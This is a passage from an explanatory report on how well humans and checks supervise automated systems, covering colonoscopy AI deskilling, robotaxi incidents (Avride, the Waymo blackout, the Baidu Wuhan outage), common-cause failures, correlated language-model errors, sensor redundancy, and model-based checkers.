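Patients face a similar problem with their own devices, as the low response to heart-rhythm alerts in the Japanese study suggests. False alarms can also annoy specialists. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied software that marks possible polyps, or growths, on a screen during a bowel examination. They report that some doctors found its sound signal especially disturbing and that false markings could be exhausting.

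### Loss of skill

A supervisor who notices an error still needs the skill to correct it. Bainbridge points out that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who spends years watching an automatic system may become an inexperienced one. The operator will also have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

Bainbridge also worried that later supervisors of automated plants might never learn to run them by hand, as the first supervisors had. People who learn to drive in cars with driver assistance could be in the same position. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

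The best-known measurement of skill loss with medical AI comes from colonoscopy. Colonoscopy isn't a form of telemedicine, but the same question applies to any clinician who has to work without the usual software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measures the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer.

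Four Polish clinics introduced polyp-detection software for colonoscopies in late 2021. After that, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. In the three months before it arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies performed on days when the software was off. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

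The study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes might explain the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, almost twice as many as in the first. The patients were also slightly younger on average. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they couldn't check whether busier doctors had hurried.

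After the software arrived, detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed.

With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than before they had it. This is perhaps the strongest reason to doubt that loss of skill is the whole explanation. The software should have made up for at least part of any lost skill, and perhaps it did, but the patients or the working conditions may also have changed in ways that made adenomas harder to find.

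Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

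The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the period before its introduction and the period after its removal. This is some evidence against lasting skill loss, but the study was too small to exclude it. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

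Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be reassuring about doctors' long-term skills but less so about an unexpected outage, because a doctor who loses the software for one morning is in much the same position as the Polish doctors on their days without it.

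### Too little time to take over

Even an alert and skilled supervisor needs time to understand what a system is doing before taking over. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a sense of the process. An operator who has to take over without warning has far less information to act on. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

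A driver who responds to a warning has to look up, understand the scene, choose between braking and steering, and act. If that takes two and a half seconds, a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 73 metres before it starts to brake or turn. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was using driver assistance on a Chinese expressway at 116 kilometres an hour, or about 32 metres a second. It warned its driver of an obstacle only seconds before it hit a barrier, and three people died.

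When the system gives no warning, the driver first has to work out that it has made an error. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped van at 30 miles an hour, and its software normally starts braking 30 metres away. The driver can't know that anything is wrong until the car passes that point without slowing. Even hard braking takes about 13 metres at that speed, so the driver has 17 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to notice the problem and press the brake.

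A driver supervising an automated car could brake early to be safe, but would keep interrupting a system that was about to brake anyway. Each time the car stops correctly, the driver has more reason to wait next time. Even drivers who watch the road carefully can therefore intervene late.

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving cars from Avride, a self-driving car developer that offers rides through Uber in Dallas. In every crash, Avride's system was driving and a human supervisor was in the driver's seat. One crash allegedly caused a minor injury. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped or slow-moving ones, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

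Jones reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that only one of the crashes was noted as involving an attempt by the operator to intervene. The Next Web makes the stronger claim that an operator tried to intervene in only one of the 16 crashes. A crash report that doesn't mention an attempt doesn't show that there was none, because the operator may have tried too late to make a difference.

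The count also can't show how often operators succeed, because an error they correct in time doesn't cause a crash. If Avride's operators had prevented 984 other crashes, they would have caught 98.4% of 1,000 dangerous errors, but the count would still be 16. To estimate the catch rate, investigators would need records of successful interventions and an assessment of which ones were necessary.

In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 cars because they could veer or merge towards a neighbouring vehicle with so little notice that operators had "inadequate time to intervene effectively" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, 2026). Avride attributes this to software that could make inaccurate sideways movements with high confidence.

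That is plausible for the lane changes, because a car that moves sideways at one metre a second closes a one-metre gap in one second. It is less convincing for the stopped vehicles and stationary objects, which the operators could probably have seen from further away. In those crashes, they may have been inattentive or waiting for the car to brake.

Avride had already restricted the cars' lane changes through updates that reached the whole fleet by late April. It later began adding a collision warning for operators. The restrictions probably matter more, because they prevent the error without relying on a person to react. A warning helps only if it comes early enough, and it needs to be independent of whatever caused the software's mistake.

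### What a remote assistant can catch

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, and a remote assistant isn't a substitute for a safety operator, who can watch continuously and intervene at any time. The assistant usually joins when the car sends a query, and answers it using images from the car's cameras.

This arrangement suits a car that has stopped because it is uncertain, since it can wait for an answer. If the images and the reply each take a quarter of a second to arrive, and the assistant needs five seconds to understand the scene and answer, a car moving at 30 miles an hour would travel about 74 metres before it received the reply.

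A remote assistant also has little chance to catch an error when the software assigns high confidence to its decision and sends no request for help. Similarly, a nurse who sees only the patients that a triage program has marked as urgent can correct over-triage, but never sees the patients whom the program has wrongly told to stay at home. To catch those errors, someone would have to check at least a sample of the cases that the software classifies as safe.

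Even when the car asks for help, the assistant can give a wrong answer, as one did about a school bus. The assistant may have a poor view of the scene and not know what happened in the previous few minutes, much like Bainbridge's operator who has to take over suddenly. The question can also narrow the assistant's attention. Someone checking whether a lane is wide enough may pay less attention to a child on the pavement.

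Companies can serve many cars with few assistants because requests are infrequent. Waymo's remote-assistance stops in California averaged about 73 an hour in the third quarter of 2026. If each took two minutes of an assistant's time, an average of two or three assistants would be busy at any moment. A company needs more staff than that because requests don't arrive evenly.

A single workstation staffed around the clock could in theory serve a fleet of 720 cars that each need two minutes of help once a day. But if 36 cars needed help at once, the last would wait 70 minutes for an answer. Waymo's assistants faced this kind of overload during a blackout in San Francisco. The ratio of cars to assistants is therefore a poor measure of safety unless it is reported with the longest waiting times and what the cars do while they wait.

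### When people and software do better together

Human checks can still be useful. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with detection software and 36.7% without it. The software suits the task because it can mark something the doctor has overlooked, and the doctor can then look more closely and reject a false marking within seconds.

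Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of this advantage is artificial, because doctors in the trials may have got used to the software and done worse than usual in the examinations without it. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without examining each trial's design. Zhou's own hospital found no significant improvement from the software in everyday use.

Access to a good model doesn't automatically improve a doctor's diagnoses. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who had a language model with others who had only conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises such research, including a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 brought no significant improvement, even though the model performed well on its own. The benefits may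 be larger when doctors are trained in AI or when the software is part of a collaborative way of working.

In one such method, the doctor and the software judge the case separately before either sees the other's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a system for this and tested it in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. After the clinician and the AI had each assessed a case, the AI synthesised the two assessments.

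An example shows why the order could matter. Suppose a doctor and a program each decide whether 1,000 patients need urgent care. The doctor is right 80% of the time and the program 90%, and their errors are independent. They will both be right for about 720 patients and both wrong for about 20. They will disagree on the other 260 or so, and the program will be right in about 180 of those cases.

Always siding with the program when it and the doctor disagree would settle 69% of the disagreements correctly and give the right answer for 900 patients, the same as using the program alone. If a closer look at the disputed cases settles 85% of them correctly, the doctor and the program together will be right about 941 patients. But if the doctor sees the program's answer first and adopts it, there will be no disagreements to show which cases need a closer look.

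The example only works if the errors are independent and there is time for a second look. It also helps if the doctor has information that the program lacks, such as how ill the patient looks. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

There is also some evidence that doctors don't simply copy AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted with medical consultations. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't, so the doctors probably didn't copy its output wholesale. But this doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error, because they may also have paid little attention to the chatbot.

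Driving rarely leaves time for two separate judgements and a discussion. People and software can still work well together if the person drives and the software checks for mistakes. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in Tempe, works this way. Its monitoring doesn't lapse during years of uneventful driving, and it can brake faster than a person.

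## Faults that strike many cars or patients at once

Every copy of a program has the same faults. If 3,000 cars run software that can't handle a traffic light that has lost power, they may all stop at such lights, whereas only a few of 3,000 human drivers would misjudge them, each for their own reasons. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause makes several supposedly separate units fail together.

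Copies of a program lack the variety in habits and experience that keeps some people from making the same mistake as others. Black ice can make many drivers skid on the same morning, and many doctors trained on the same outdated guideline may make the same mistake, but some drivers slow down early and some doctors question the guideline. Cars running the same program often also share a server, a phone network and a team of remote assistants, and a failure in any of these can stop a whole fleet even if the software in each car works.

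### Same number of failures, different timing

Suppose a company runs 3,000 driverless cars, and each stops in a traffic lane and needs rescuing once a year on average. The company has ten recovery crews, and a crew takes an hour to clear a car. The cars could fail independently, or a shared fault could stop all of them at the same moment, once a year on average.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
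| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected failures a year | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Typical pattern | One car every three hours | 3,000 cars at once |
| Time to clear the last car | About an hour | 300 hours |
| Chance of a year with no failures | Practically zero | 37% |

When cars fail independently, a crew is almost always free, because the chance that more than ten cars fail in the same hour is less than one in a trillion. But after a shared fault, the last car waits twelve and a half days for a crew. To clear all the cars in two hours, the company would need 1,500 crews, which would be idle for almost all of the rest of the year.

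In practice, many cars could drive away once the company fixed the fault. But the crews would have to get through the traffic jams the stopped cars had caused, so each rescue would take longer.

A shared fault is also harder to detect from a company's record. If the failures were independent, the company would have a good estimate of their rate within weeks. With the shared fault, more than a third of such companies would have no stopped cars in their first year.

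Even a small shared risk matters. If the shared fault accounted for only 1% of the expected failures, it would cause an average of 30 a year, because the whole fleet would stop about once a century. A regulator responsible for 50 such fleets would then expect one of them to stop about every two years.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

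The first signals failed around noon, and by Waymo's account its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and replies slowed. Cars waiting for a reply stayed where they were, some in the middle of intersections.

A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose the assistants covering a city can answer 20 requests a minute. If 22 arrive each minute, 60 cars are waiting after half an hour, and a new request takes three minutes to reach an assistant. If 30 arrive each minute, about a third more, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour and the delay is 15 minutes, five times as long.

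Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for its entire global fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. They worked in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, as The Voice of San Francisco reports. Spreading them over three places protects the service if one call centre loses power, but it doesn't help when cars in one city send more requests than all the assistants can answer.

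Waymo emphasises that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 stuck Waymo cars manually. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself.

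Both accounts can be true, but the 7,000 crossings are hard to judge without the number of failed attempts. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, or about one for every four or five successful crossings. The comparison is rough because some of those cars may have been stuck in ordinary traffic, and others may have crossed successfully after a long wait.

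SFCTA describes the figure as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That is probably a misreading, because Fortune reports that Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city, so some must have stopped more than once. In January, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, it also declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic.

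Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the software in Waymo's cars didn't appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

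Waymo blames a backlog of requests, which supports his point about capacity. His point about timing is also reasonable. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine, and the company paused service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). The pause came about an hour after the surge in requests began. An earlier pause would have kept more cars off the road, but cars already on a trip would still have had to cross dark intersections to finish it or to park.

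### When the human check becomes the shared weakness

Waymo had added the confirmation requests to make its cars safer, and they probably did help when a single car met a dark signal. During the blackout, however, the requests made hundreds of cars depend on the same few dozen people. Emergency services also depended on Waymo's staff, who answered a hotline for first responders. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had slowed those answers too, and one city employee spent nearly an hour on hold, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

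CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the 5G network failed, whereas Waymo says the link worked but its staff were overloaded. The difference matters because extra assistants can't help a car that has no connection. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blames regulators for requiring a 5G connection and says the cars could have pulled over without one.

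In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, suggests that poor management of the queue for assistance may have made the delays worse. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A can't move until car B does, car A will still be stuck after an assistant answers it first. A system that treats each car as independent can't put the requests in the right order.

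Smith also questions whether a car that waits in a live lane for advice counts as Level 4, which means needing no human help. He argues that Level 3 may be more accurate if the car pauses where a human driver wouldn't. On this view, the blackout revealed that the cars already depended on people.

### The Wuhan outage

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began receiving reports of driverless taxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. In a video cited by The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a traffic police officer says that at least 100 had stopped. Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of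 the taxis.

Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger whose taxi stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. His trip should have taken 20 minutes but took nearly two hours, and nobody answered his repeated calls to customer service. About half an hour after the car stopped, he received an automated message giving a "network issue" as the cause. He could open the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by.

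The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. This suggests that it could still drive but that the outage had left it without an instruction or permission to move. A car that can still drive should pull over before it stops, if it can do so safely. Stopping in a live lane puts the passenger at risk of a rear-end collision, and a hundred such stops at once endanger many people.

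Neither Baidu nor the authorities appear to have published a detailed explanation of the cause. The police's preliminary explanation was "system failure", which could describe almost any fault. On 2 April a city transport official promised to publish the findings of an investigation. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the outage or what it had changed.

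Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system and that their driving software had not failed. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), states this as fact but cites no official finding. The explanation is plausible because a hundred cars are very unlikely to develop separate faults on the same evening. But a crashed server or a bad command sent to every car could have had the same effect, and each of these faults would need a different repair.

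### What Chinese regulators did

Regulators acted before the incident had been publicly explained. On 14 April, China's industry ministry told local authorities to inspect their road tests and correct any problems, according to AsiaOne's *China orders safety checks on smart vehicle road tests after robotaxi incident*. Regulators also stopped issuing new permits, so companies couldn't add driverless cars, start new tests or expand to new cities, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

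The freeze also affected companies whose cars had kept running. This makes sense if regulators suspected that other fleets had the same weakness. But no cause has been published, so those companies cannot easily tell whether they share Baidu's fault.

China gradually resumed issuing robotaxi permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Baidu's Wuhan service reopened in some outlying districts in early August, after being closed for about four months. FintecDaily says the roads there are simpler and quieter than in the centre.

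A new mandatory standard may matter more than the freeze. The draft, finished in June, requires a car to control itself safely with its onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, 凤凰网 reports. Under that rule, a lost connection should no longer leave a hundred cars waiting in traffic for instructions. On 21 October, a deputy industry minister said the ministry would work to put the national standard into practice (唐, 2026, *工业和信息化部：稳妥有序扩大智能网联汽车场景应用*).

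### A heart-monitoring fault that lasted two years

In San Francisco and Wuhan, people on the street could see the failure within minutes. A similar fault in medicine can stay hidden much longer, because the patients are in separate homes and don't know about one another.

Philips monitors people outside hospital for dangerous heart rhythms. Each patient wears a small device that sends recordings to Philips, where software passes suspicious ones to technicians, who review them and alert the patient's doctor if necessary. Between July 2022 and July 2024, the software failed to send some of the suspicious recordings to the technicians, according to the FDA's recall notice.

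The missed events included atrial fibrillation, pauses in the heartbeat and ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class and listed reports of 109 injuries and two deaths. As with the glucose sensors, these reports don't prove that the fault caused the harm, and they may not include every injury.

The monitors could record a dangerous heart rhythm correctly, and skilled technicians were available to review it. But all the patients depended on the same software to send their recordings to the technicians, who couldn't catch an error in a recording they never received. The doctor had little reason to suspect a missed alert, because a normal heart rhythm wouldn't trigger one either.

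A careless technician might have missed events during one shift, and a colleague might have noticed. The software fault affected patients across many clinics for two years, yet each clinic would have seen only a small part of the pattern. Philips was in a better position to detect it, since it could have compared the number of suspicious recordings that arrived each day with the number technicians reviewed.

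### An outage across many hospitals

Hospitals also share software that has no medical function. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) used internet scans to examine 2,232 US hospitals and found disruptions at 759 of them, or 34%. More than 200 of the affected services were directly related to patient care.

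CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed that the affected hospitals used its software. Some of the disruptions may therefore have had other causes. The scans also couldn't show whether any patients were harmed. But a single update clearly disrupted health care in many places at once.

Faults that strike many hospitals at once undermine a common backup plan. A hospital whose computers fail can usually send patients to a neighbouring hospital or ask a specialist elsewhere to help by video. If each of two hospitals independently loses its computers on one day in 1,000, both lose them on the same day about once in a million days. If a tenth of those failures come from software they share, both lose them about once in 10,000 days, a hundred times as often.

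### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A hospital can choose a backup supplier that doesn't use the same security software, but it is harder to tell whether two language models are independent. Even when different companies train them, the companies use largely the same public text and similar methods, so the models may learn the same misconceptions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models that choose at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even across companies.

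Some of this agreement may be due to the tests. A question can have one especially plausible wrong option, or the answer key may be wrong, in which case good models will give the same answer and be marked wrong. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor substitute for a conversation with a patient. Still, the results suggest that a second model isn't a fully independent check.

In the triage tests, ChatGPT Health and newer models from three companies often rated the same worsening asthma attack as less than an emergency. This may be one such shared mistake, though doctors may disagree about the case. If the patient did need emergency care, a second chatbot would often have given the same bad advice.

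Suppose a clinic runs two models on 1,000 cases and sends a case to a doctor only when their answers differ. Each model is wrong in 100 cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in about ten cases. If each case has three equally likely wrong answers, the models give the same wrong answer in about three of those ten, and the doctor never sees them. If the models tend to fail on the same cases, both might be wrong in 50. If they then give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the doctor never sees 30 of the errors, about ten times as many as before, even though each model is just as accurate.

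Shared errors matter even more when many health services build on a few models. A patient might get matching answers from a symptom app, an insurer's chatbot and a clinic's online assistant, and take the agreement as strong confirmation. If all three services use the same model, the answers may not be independent, and one error could appear in all of them. An outage at the model's supplier could also stop all three services.

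In *Picking on the Same Person?*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied whether systems with shared components tend to fail the same individuals. Sharing training data consistently made this worse. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Products from different companies can therefore make the same errors, so a clinic that wants to use a second product as an independent check needs to measure how often both fail on the same cases.

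### One correction for every unit

Using the same software in every car also has an advantage, because a company can fix all the copies at once, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo began to send its whole fleet an update with information about regional power cuts, so that its cars could cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights were out.

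When a fault appears in one car at a time, correcting the whole fleet after the first few errors can prevent most of the rest. Suppose a defect causes 3,000 independent errors a year across a fleet, or about eight a day. If the company recognises the defect after ten errors and corrects every car a day later, the fleet will have made about 18 errors instead of 3,000. But when a shared fault stops the whole fleet at once, most of the damage is done before anyone can learn from it.

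In medicine, a correction may also come too late for many of the people affected. Philips could correct its software for future recordings, but the fix would not alert the doctor of someone whose heart had paused in 2022. Someone has to find the missed recordings, work out which still matter and contact the patients, whereas a car that has crossed an intersection safely needs no follow-up.

The update system that delivers a correction to every car or device can also spread a new fault to all of them. Updates caused both the CrowdStrike failure and the fault that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

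A correction may also fix one trigger but leave the shared weakness in place. Stalled Waymo cars caused gridlock again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor asked for statewide rules on robotaxis in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Better information about power cuts wouldn't help a car in a holiday crowd. Cars that could move out of a traffic lane without waiting for an assistant would be safer in both situations.

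## Building systems that detect their own errors and fail safely

Human supervisors miss many errors, and in San Francisco the human check became the bottleneck, so engineers also try to build systems that catch their own errors. Such a system must detect when an output may be wrong and have a safe alternative to acting on it.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Redundancy means giving the same job to two or more channels, so that one can still do it if another fails. A channel might be a sensor with its software, or a language model that answers a medical question.

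Suppose each of two channels fails with probability p, and a share β (beta) of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables both. The shared cause occurs with probability βp. Each channel also fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)p, and the chance that both do so at once is that number squared. The chance that both channels fail is therefore:

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The sum double-counts the rare overlap of the two cases, but this makes almost no difference when p is small. If each channel fails once in 1,000 uses, the results are as follows.

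| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Chance that both channels fail |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

If β, the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause affecting both channels, is 10%, a redundant pair is only ten times as reliable as one channel. The shared cause accounts for more than 99% of the joint failures, so a third channel with the same weakness would barely help. Making each channel ten times as reliable would make the pair only about ten times as reliable, unless β also fell.

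Engineers can rarely measure β well. If a joint failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, they would need about 100,000 uses to observe ten. β can also change with conditions, because two sensors that fail independently in clear air may fail together in fog.

### Cameras, radar and lidar

The main argument for putting several types of sensor on a car is that they fail for different reasons. Low sun can blind two cameras at once, but radar can still detect the vehicle ahead. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that lidar captures precise shapes, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed through rain, fog and dust. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*.

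Different sensors can still share weaknesses. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* finds that many hazards for cameras, such as transparent or reflective surfaces, also degrade lidar data because the two sensors work on overlapping principles. A glass barrier, for example, might cause errors in both.

One type of sensor also can't always replace another. Radar, for example, can't read the colour of a traffic light. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, says that the sensor types are "not backups to each other", according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. He values them mainly because together they give a much better view than any one alone, though he adds that the other sensors help when a leaf covers a camera.

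The software that combines sensor readings can also be a shared cause of error. In sensor fusion, a car merges all its readings into one picture of its surroundings, so a merging mistake affects that picture however many sensors there are. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, argues that fusion therefore gives a car complementary sensors but not real redundancy. Its own design uses cameras to build one picture of the whole scene, and radar and lidar to build a separate one.

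This separation should lower β, but it gives each channel less evidence, which may raise p. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 uses, with a tenth of the failures shared, are about as reliable as a single fused system that fails once in 10,000. Outsiders don't have the numbers needed to determine which design is safer.

### The case for cameras alone

Tesla relies on cameras alone, which is cheaper. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out that serving the American market will eventually take millions of vehicles, so the cost of each one matters. Extra sensors also add wiring, weight and parts that can break, as ASCII.jp's *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー* (2026) notes. Dolgov concedes that humans drive with their eyes, and he considers cameras a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human drivers. But he thinks progress with them levels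 off too early for a car that should be much safer than people.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claims that radar and lidar reduce safety. If they disagree with the cameras, he asked, "which one wins?" According to Teslarati, he said Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

A crude way of settling disagreements between sensors can make a car perform worse. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of real obstacles and reports an obstacle on 1% of clear stretches of road, and the sensors err independently.

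| When the car brakes | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor reports an obstacle (only one fitted) | 5% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors reports one | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors report one | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors report one | 0.73% | 0.03% |

A car with two sensors can brake when either one detects an obstacle, which nearly doubles false alarms, or only when both do, which nearly doubles missed obstacles. With three sensors, a majority vote reduces both kinds of error. Fusion software can do better than a vote by giving each sensor more weight in the conditions that suit it, for example by relying more on radar in fog. Tesla may well have been better off without a radar whose false alarms its software handled badly, but that wouldn't show that every combination of sensors is worse than cameras alone.

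Musk also claimed that the problem was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo was already testing there, and Waymo has since carried passengers on freeways.

Recent evidence counts against relying on cameras alone. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, all involving Tesla's camera-only system. According to DonanımHaber, Musk said in October 2026 that detecting objects in low light was one of the main obstacles to running Tesla's Robotaxi service later at night.

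That month Sterling Anderson, a former head of Tesla's Autopilot programme, also criticised the decision to drop radar. He argued that radar measures relative speed directly and can work when glare, dust or fog obscures a camera's view, according to Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk*. Anderson has a commercial interest in the dispute because he is now chief product officer at General Motors, which is developing a system with all three types of sensor.

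Comparing Waymo's and Tesla's crash records wouldn't show whether several types of sensor are safer than cameras alone, because the companies' cars also differ in their software, their maps and the roads they drive on. But the case for several types of sensor is stronger for a driverless car, because nobody on board can take over when glare blinds the cameras.

### A second model as a checker

Redundancy can also help with medical advice if a second language model checks the first one's answer. But models share many mistakes, so β may be large. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured the effect of this check.

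Researchers built 100 cases from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians, most of them specialists, then rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each could do. An AI system could make a severe error by recommending a dangerous action or by leaving out a vital one.

The 24 systems in the main comparison made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice. These rates come from selected cases that puzzled the original doctors, and they don't measure how many patients would be harmed.

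Wu and colleagues then had some models revise their own answers and others revise or combine answers from different models. Reviewing another model's answer raised the overall score by an average of 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did. Which model made the final revision mattered more. Some teams of models did no better than the best model on its own, presumably because a weak reviewer can spoil a good answer.

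A checker reading a care plan can question a wrong dose, but a missing blood test is harder to notice because nothing in the plan points to it. The checker might catch more omissions if it wrote its own plan before seeing the first one and then compared the two.

A language model is probably more reliable at checking whether a plan includes a pregnancy test than at rating the plan's safety out of ten. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites Nasser's finding that language models hardly agreed with one another when they gave answers absolute scores. Their agreement was 0.042 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Wu and colleagues used models to compare answers with the physicians' list of actions, the models agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.80 compared with 0.78 on a similar scale). Most patients' questions don't come with an expert's list,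 so somebody has to write one, at least for the dangerous conditions.

### Simple monitors

A checker can be much simpler than the system it checks. A self-driving car's planner weighs so many factors that engineers can't examine every situation it might meet. A runtime monitor is a separate program that compares each path the planner proposes with a few fixed limits. If a path breaks a limit, the monitor rejects it and triggers a preset manoeuvre, usually braking.

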